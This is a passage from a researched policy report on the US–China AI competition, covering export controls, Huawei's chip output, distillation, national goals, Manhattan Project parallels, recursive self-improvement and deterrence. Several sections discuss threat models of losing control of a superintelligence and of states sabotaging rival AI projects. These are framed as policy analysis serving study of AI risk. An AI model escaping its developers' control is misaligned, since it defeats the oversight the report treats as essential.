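Even under more generous assumptions about memory, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory factories, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a very large increase but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. The case for China overtaking the United States is stronger after 2030, when China might have EUV machines and American companies might be short of electricity, but forecasts that far ahead are largely guesswork.

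### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than one might expect from these figures. The best ones score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the lag at three to six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

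The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. On Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one had 1,464. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays a description of the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A joint American and British assessment found a much clearer gap in cyber capabilities, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 performing significantly below the newest American models.

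The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training as China, and that this alone would imply a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the smaller actual gap to distillation, which it thinks closes about half of the difference. Saif Khan, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

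The chips used to train Chinese models are often disputed. Meituan says it trained LongCat on domestic chips, but DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* blamed much of the difficulty on buggy, poorly documented software, and expected Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they could get them. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The companies could only have obtained these chips by smuggling or renting them. Moonshot has also been accused of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

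A company can have a good model and still lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants to use it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, it came close to its server limit and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

### Have the controls slowed China or helped its chipmakers?

China would probably have less computing power than the United States even without American export controls, because its companies spend less. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American technology companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion it expected from their main Chinese counterparts. That is very close to the gap in computing power, where the American share is 7.2 times China's. The similarity does not show that lower spending caused the gap, since Chinese companies might have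 spent more if they could have bought better chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the record of the export controls "incredibly successful".

There is better evidence that the controls matter. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and American officials returned the applications without acting on them. According to ChinaTalk, those chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that China rents. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, but these two evidently had plans, and probably the money, for far more chips than they could obtain.

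The controls have also given Huawei more customers. In 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, after American restrictions stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. With more customers, more engineers find faults in Huawei's software, which should help the company improve it. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to computing power and capital had helped push Chinese developers to build more efficient models.

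Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the United States restricted exports of AI chips. Huawei released its software for AI chips in 2018, four years before the first controls. Chinese regulators have since told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. The Institute for Progress argues that selling American chips to China would therefore do little to slow Huawei, which already cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

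That argument depends on the difference between controls on finished chips and controls on chipmaking. Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips order more from Huawei, but Huawei cannot fill all the orders without foreign HBM and EUV machines. So far the limits on production have probably had the larger effect, and on Epoch AI's figures they will until at least 2028. The extra orders and state support may help Chinese chipmakers later, but nobody can yet say by how much. The first good test will come in 2027, after the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. If Huawei's output falls, that will be strong evidence that the controls on memory work, but if it keeps growing with Chinese HBM, the controls will have delayed China by less than Epoch AI expects.

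It will be harder to separate the effect of chips on Chinese models from the effect of distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities that China develops from its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. A single figure for the lag combines the two. Washington restricted rented chips in November 2026, and ChinaTalk estimates that every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops will delay the country's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. But in the preceding months Anthropic had also cut the data that distillers collect from its models, by 90–99% according to the company. If Chinese models now fall further behind, either change could be the reason. A chip shortage should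 lead to smaller training runs and limits on customers, whereas a loss of distillation should most affect the skills that Chinese developers had been copying, even at companies with plenty of chips.

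## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

Chinese developers stay within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips, but the two countries may be pursuing different goals. The leading American AI companies openly aim at AGI or superintelligence, while the Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. American officials all want to lead, but they disagree about what leading means. The two governments do compete directly over chips.

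Four kinds of evidence would point to a race: leaders say they want to reach the same result first, they spend as if time matters more than money, they hide their progress, and each side changes its plans when the other moves. None of these is conclusive by itself, because a government can conceal its goals or react to a rival that has dropped out, as the United States did with Germany in 1942.

### What does Washington want to win?

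The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's cover has the tagline "Winning the Race", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes, and the plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the plan's main measures: fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws, and more government purchases of AI, especially for defence.

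Under the plan, the United States would win mainly by getting other countries to adopt American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, defined victory as "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called predictions of imminent AGI harmful and already disproved.

Officials under President Biden had a different goal. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces the chip controls of October 2022 partly to a fear that an authoritarian China would reach AGI first and use it as a strategic tool. Talk of a race can therefore support opposite policies. A government that wants to reach AGI first should keep chips from its rival, but one that wants its technology used everywhere has a reason to sell them. This helps explain why Washington banned the H20 and then allowed the much faster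 H200.

Industry is similarly divided. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Each view suits the speaker's company, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and AMD sells chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. That is a fair inference if the race is to AGI, but not if it is for customers.

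The US government has no crash programme for AGI either. Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the Commission's call for one had not yet much influenced American policy, and that most politicians simply wanted to keep a general technological lead over China. The Genesis Mission, launched later that year, is for scientific research, not AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that officials would start asking for an "AGI Manhattan Project" around 2026 or 2027. By late 2026 the government had briefly required licences for two of Anthropic's models, but it had not taken over any company's work.

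American politicians have used the race much more consistently to argue against restrictions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties, including a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said America had to beat China. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the same senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The argument continued in 2026. In the spring Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for more international cooperation on AI rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September, when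 Amodei and others were calling for a slower pace.

In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race" and Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". If Bessent is right, the United States has some room to slow down.

### What do Chinese documents say?

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But China's main current AI policy, AI Plus, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It directs officials to spread AI through many industries, as the Internet Plus policy of 2015 did with the internet. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.

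The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which implies wide application more than a superhuman mind. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

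These documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants its officials to do with AI, but weaker evidence that it has no other goals, because no government would announce a secret project in an industrial policy. Transformer therefore also looks at China's actions. It finds no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. Such a move would be hard to hide from the Chinese companies that lost their chips. But the US government has not pooled chips either, so the same test would show only that neither state is racing to AGI, not whether companies are.

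Chinese company heads are more ambitious than their government. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

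Some Chinese researchers also disagree with American companies about how to reach AGI. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that more compute and larger language models will produce it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for AGI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots and factories is also a way of pursuing AGI, and a comparison of training runs leaves it out.

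Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer, says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, pushed by both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says betting everything on compute would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. On this account, China's goal depends partly on what it can buy, and a government that emphasised practical uses because it lacked chips might change its priorities if it got them.

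Several observations suggest that China is more interested in AGI than its official plans indicate. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but deny that it has turned away from AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a state investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. It also cites reports that the Chinese authorities warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, where they might reveal secrets or be detained. Beijing evidently considers these people valuable, but it would whether it wanted AGI or simply a strong AI industry.

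The evidence for an arms race is stronger in military AI. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the U.S.-China Commission accused China in November 2026 of seeking Nvidia chips for military uses. The commission is an American body whose job is to look for such threats, so Chinese documents would be better evidence. Still, either army is unlikely to ignore AI. This kind of race can continue for decades without anyone reaching AGI, because an army benefits from each better drone or targeting system as soon as it is deployed.

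### Is the race a Western story?

The best-known critic of the claim that the two countries are racing is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the governance of AI. His article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that U.S. companies are. In an earlier essay, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He says that the claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance comes almost entirely from Western speakers, many of whom gain from it through investment, looser rules or influence. He concludes that the existing race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States.

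There is good evidence that people have used the story of a race with China to seek public money and looser rules. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions in public money to help OpenAI compete with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

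A claim can still be true even if the people making it profit from it. The critics are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the same point. The publicly checkable evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is the wording of the Chinese plans and the lack of pooled chips.

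He also claims that the story could come true. Rendall and colleagues share this worry. They think China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to start if it believes the United States is racing. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, also objects to describing AI as a contest that one superpower must lose. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the contributors' warning that this description can become self-fulfilling by narrowing political choices.

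The main reply is that capabilities matter more than slogans. A Chinese model that can break into American computers is dangerous whether its developers were trying to build AGI or a commercial product such as a shopping assistant. Intentions can also change quickly. Stalin's uranium project was small in July 1945 but no longer small by the end of August, after Hiroshima. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

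Judging a rival by capability alone led Compton to fear German bombs in 1943. It is more useful to ask how long a rival would take to catch up if it changed its goals, and how soon others would notice. Kurchatov took four years to catch up, partly because he had to build reactors from almost nothing. China already has developers a few months behind the frontier, so the United States would have far less time to respond if Beijing changed its goals. China's shortage of chips therefore gives the United States more security than the modest wording of China's Five-Year Plan does.

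Analysts disagree partly about whether there is a finish line. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that there is no "clear end point or a shiny medal for first place". Governments may race even without one, because prestige can be reason enough, as it was in the contest to reach the Moon. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the United States tends to define the competition as a race to AGI. That definition fits American companies better than it fits the Action Plan.

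### Rival companies in place of one secret project

The US government was the Manhattan Project's only owner and only customer, and hardly anyone outside the project knew it existed. Several rival companies build frontier AI, sell it to the public and publish part of their research.

The difference also affects how easily the work could be stopped. Roosevelt could have ended the American bomb programme with a single order. An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to an American competitor, so its executives have a reason to hurry even if China does nothing. An agreement with Beijing would remove only one of the pressures on them.

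The companies also disclose far more than Groves did. A Chinese developer can read their papers, rent access to many of their models and train its own models on their answers, whereas Kurchatov needed Fuchs's spying. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. American companies would probably publish less if they or the government came to see the contest as military.

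*China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (Burnham and Fixler, 2025) attributes the wartime project's success to decades of publicly funded basic science and to the refugees whom an open society attracted, rather than to the sudden dash usually described. It argues that China is now applying this lesson better than the United States. The refugees were essential, but the project also depended on the industrial plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which were built during the war.

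Private companies are spending far more on AI than the government spent on the bomb, even allowing for the growth of the economy. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) converts peak-year spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme into today's money by applying the same shares of GDP. The last row uses Goldman Sachs's forecast of investment by the largest American technology companies.

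| | Share of US GDP | In an economy of $30.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Largest technology companies, 2026 | 2.5% | $764 billion |

The American companies' spending, as a share of GDP, is about six times the Manhattan Project's. Some of it pays for ordinary cloud services, and the companies expect to earn it back from customers, whereas nobody expected Hanford to earn back its cost. Goldman's forecast for the main Chinese companies, $102 billion, is about 0.5% of China's GDP, which is also slightly more than the share the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in 1944. Judged by spending, the American companies are racing hard, while the Chinese companies are spending heavily but on a smaller scale.

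Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the US government could carry out if it took control of private chips and spent as much of GDP each year as the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed that 80% of the budget bought hardware, that each dollar bought 30% more computing speed every year, and that the run used 40% of the chips' top speed for 100 days. Three years of spending would then allow a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. When they instead projected Nvidia's sales, they got 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and a somewhat larger run. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times what xAI used for Grok 4.

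Such a run would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could order suppliers to serve the project first. They also listed serious obstacles: a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, a sudden government order could push up prices, and engineers need time to test their methods at intermediate sizes whatever the budget.

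Berg and Ho made their estimate in July 2025, and private companies have since reached much of it without government help. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Nvidia adds 23 million in 2026 and the American share stays at 72%, the United States will have about 31 million a year earlier than they expected. The government's main contribution would therefore be to bring the chips together. Berg and Ho calculated that this alone would multiply the computing power of the largest project four or five times, and advance it by about a year. Epoch AI's later figures put the computing power of all AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 at about eight times what OpenAI was using. But if the government took all those chips, it would shut down the services whose revenue helps pay for new chips.

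Pooling could matter even more to China, where chips are scattered among many owners. Estimates from 2026 put China's total at two to six million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, which Beijing could not simply seize. Even so, a Chinese state project might briefly have more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the project would have to take chips from the businesses that AI Plus is supposed to help, and nothing suggests that Beijing wants to.

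A state project would also threaten other countries more than a group of companies would. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the danger of war as high under an American national project and as medium if private companies continue with little government involvement. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI, and the ratings are their own judgements. But Beijing would have clear reason to fear a programme whose declared purpose was to reach AGI before China.

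### Do export controls create the rivalry?

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, the other responds, and both end up worse off. A simple example shows how talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. Suppose two governments each value the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
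|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is below one half. If American speeches and chip controls raise Beijing's estimate of *p* from 30% to 60%, Beijing should start racing, although both governments would have preferred that neither did. Reassurance could reverse this by lowering Beijing's estimate again.

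Suppose that racing while the rival holds back is worth 4 instead of 2, because the winner gains lasting dominance. Racing is then worth 4 − 3*p* and holding back 3 − 3*p*, so racing is better whatever the rival does. In that case, the two countries would race even without the slogans, and reassuring each other would not stop them.

Chinese policy since 2022 fits the idea of a security dilemma in chips fairly well. Beijing has told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, restricted imports of the H20 and extended its rare-earth rules to foreign products, as Washington had done with its chip rules. In 2025 it also summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025), an Australian university, predicted that China would respond by pushing harder for self-sufficiency. The Shenzhen laboratory that built a prototype EUV machine is the Chinese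 effort that most resembles the Manhattan Project.

China wanted to make its own chips before the export controls, and the controls made that goal more urgent. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan. China has used rare earths as leverage, which supports part of this account, but the warning about Taiwan is a forecast.

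There is much less evidence that the controls have pushed Beijing towards AGI. More than three years after the first controls, the Five-Year Plan still contained only a promise to "explore" AGI. American pressure may have affected Chinese debate, though. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant told her that its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, but a security dilemma would work in this way, by weakening those who favour holding back.

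Supporters can answer that the controls are a precaution. If Beijing does decide to race for AGI, it will start with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. The drawback is that Chinese leaders cannot easily tell a precaution from an attempt to hold their country down, and some American officials have described the controls as an attempt to win. Whether the protection outweighs this drawback depends largely on how much a country would lose by coming second.

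## Would the country that gets there first win?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not get the Soviet Union to do what it wanted. Some people expect a lead in AI to matter more because AI could speed up its own development, so that a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could resist. AI already speeds up AI research, but probably not by enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. It is much less certain that better AI would let one nuclear power dominate another.

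### Four years as the only nuclear power

In September 1945 James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing important. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. He broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for eleven months.

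The United States had few atomic bombs in the late 1940s: two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to declassified figures. Specialists needed about two days to assemble one, and few aircraft could carry it. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

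Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Truman's government had military reasons to refuse, as the Harmon report shows, and many Americans would have found an unprovoked attack repugnant. Officials also thought they had time, since they did not expect a Soviet bomb as early as 1949.

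The bomb still gave the United States a real advantage, though far short of the power to dictate terms. Truman could shrink the wartime army while promising to defend Western Europe, a promise the NATO treaty made formal in April 1949.

An AI monopoly might take effect faster than this slowly growing arsenal did, because on the day training finished, a country with a superior model could run as many copies as it had chips for.

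### The argument for a decisive advantage

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead big enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. The United States met neither condition in 1948.

The argument that AI would provide such an advantage requires four premises to be true: AI speeds up AI research, a small lead therefore grows, the leader can turn its lead into military or economic dominance, and rivals cannot copy or stop the project in time. Someone who assigns each premise a 60% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of a decisive advantage at 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A government might still find 13% alarming if the result would be domination by an enemy.

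### Does AI research already feed on itself?

Better models can help researchers find better training methods, which produce better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. They write *A* for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when *A* rises by 1%:

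total elasticity = effect of *A* on discovery directly + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of *A* on capability)

The direct effect accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, this effect is well below 1. The part in brackets is the new loop through AI. Progress accelerates on its own only if the total is above 1.

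If the total is 0.6, doubling *A* multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. But researchers must then add twice as much efficiency for the same percentage gain, so the growth rate falls by about a quarter, and falls again after the next doubling. If the total is 1.2, doubling *A* multiplies the pace of discovery by 2.3, so the growth rate rises by 15% and keeps rising.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. Their rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise makes research 2.4 times as productive (1.09¹⁰), compared with four times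 at the threshold. AI therefore already makes AI research more productive, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration. They also find ample evidence that the percentage gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The gap between 9% and 15% is fairly uncertain. Published estimates of how much algorithms improve each year, across the whole training process, include factors of 3.5 and 10. For the same growth in research effort, the higher figure implies almost twice the return to research. An error of that size could close the gap or make it much wider.

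The loop could also weaken as it runs. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a thousand automated researchers sharing a few chips may get little more done than a hundred. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments was inconclusive. If progress is limited by the number of experiments, the country with more chips will benefit most from automated research.

AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two parts each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute as before, a 1.8-fold improvement, and further progress on that part alone could never raise the overall improvement above twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely. A spurt might last long enough to upset the balance between two countries even if it later died out.

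### Would a small lead grow?

The faster AI advances, the more a lead of a few months matters. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, even if the follower reached the same point six months later. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Leopold Aschenbrenner for this reason thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Those months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

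The lead would lengthen only if the leader's AI helped the leader more than the follower, which depends on how much of the leader's improvements leak to rivals. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers at once and finds that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field even when it isn't for any single developer. In that case, a leader that stopped sharing might not pull away, because its own improvements would be too weak to make its progress accelerate. If it kept sharing, its rivals would accelerate too.

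*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AI spreads quickly through many channels and that efficiency gains let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources. China's short lag supports this for now. But much of the catching up relies on distillation, which a leader could prevent by keeping its best model for internal research. The second premise therefore seems more likely to hold for a secretive leader whose loop has passed the threshold than for today's companies, which sell access to their models.

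### Would better AI bring dominance?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation. AI might make that possible by finding submarines, locating every mobile missile launcher, or creating an effective missile defence.

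Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against China or Russia, and it would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear warheads, and each has the same independent chance of escaping destruction. For a 90% chance that none gets through, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each one (0.9^(1/200)). Stopping 95% would leave about ten. A real attacker's failures would not be independent, since one mistaken assumption could let many warheads through together. Nobody could test the whole system beforehand, either.

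According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues respond by citing a comparison with gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it does not support any particular estimate, and the weapons that would neutralise existing missiles have not been built.

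The economic route to dominance looks slower. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, and that inventing it first matters less. In his account, the United States became the leading industrial power around 1900 because it trained a wide base of engineers to use new machinery, although Germany led in chemistry. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Ding and Allan Dafoe to argue that gradual gains from AI would spread across borders, so a state could stay competitive without being at the frontier. If so, China's policy of putting AI into many industries could matter more than whether its best model is six months behind the best American one.

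People had to learn to use earlier technologies, whereas an AI that could do most jobs might do much of the work of putting itself to use. This would shorten the delay, but firms would still need to build machines, get permits and trust the results. The model of Cunningham and colleagues also allows AI to become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at the work most of the economy needs. A country could then lead in AI research for some time without gaining much in economic output or weapons.

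### Could rivals copy it or stop it?

Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that any company could protect its models from a determined superpower. They write that doing so would take years of extreme effort, and that a secret project would lose the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Data centres would take three to five times as long to build if they were buried.

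China's shortage of chips to run a stolen model is therefore a better reason than American secrecy to think that a lead could last. But the shortage would not stop China from trying to destroy an American project it could not copy. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the resulting dilemma: rivals may keep pace with the project if spies can get in, and may decide to attack it if spies cannot.

### The Manhattan Trap

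Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that anyone who believes this should fear the race.

A nuclear-armed rival with the same belief would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might strike data centres or chip factories before the project finished. In one war game about such a race, the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, though the results of war games depend on the rules their designers choose. Developers would also be more likely to lose control of the AI. It could put one country's military ahead of every other only if it improved extremely quickly, which would leave developers little time to check whether their control methods still worked. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over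 their own country's courts, legislature and army as over China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, like the two governments in the earlier example that would hold back if they trusted each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, say its supporters see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows one state's payoffs in each dilemma. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

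| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the trust dilemma's payoffs, a country does better to hold back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. Inspectors could therefore make restraint worthwhile even if they were far from certain that the rival was complying. The two camps disagree over whether winning alone is better than both sides holding back. The answer depends on how likely the winner is to start a war or lose control of its own system.

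Katzke and Futerman also show how a sensible government could end up racing. Suppose Washington sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Washington considers those outcomes equally bad, then by its own estimate, going ahead halves the chance of disaster. If an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10%, abstaining would be safer.

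According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton said the highest acceptable chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

The argument has gaps. An official could consistently believe that AI will be decisive and that engineers will control it without much difficulty. The people deciding whether to race may not regard concentrated power as a danger if they expect to hold it. The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. A government that wants better AI for its economy and army, which is roughly what Washington's published plans describe, can reject the trap's starting assumption and carry on. The argument works well against those who call for an emergency programme on the grounds that the first to finish will rule, since their reason for hurrying is also China's reason for trying to stop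 them.

*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes ways the United States could calm that fear, including diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, and limiting who in the government may use them. Some American statements have had the opposite effect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which is unlikely to reassure readers in Beijing.

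### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think no state will try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence if each expects the others to disable its project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the United States and China.

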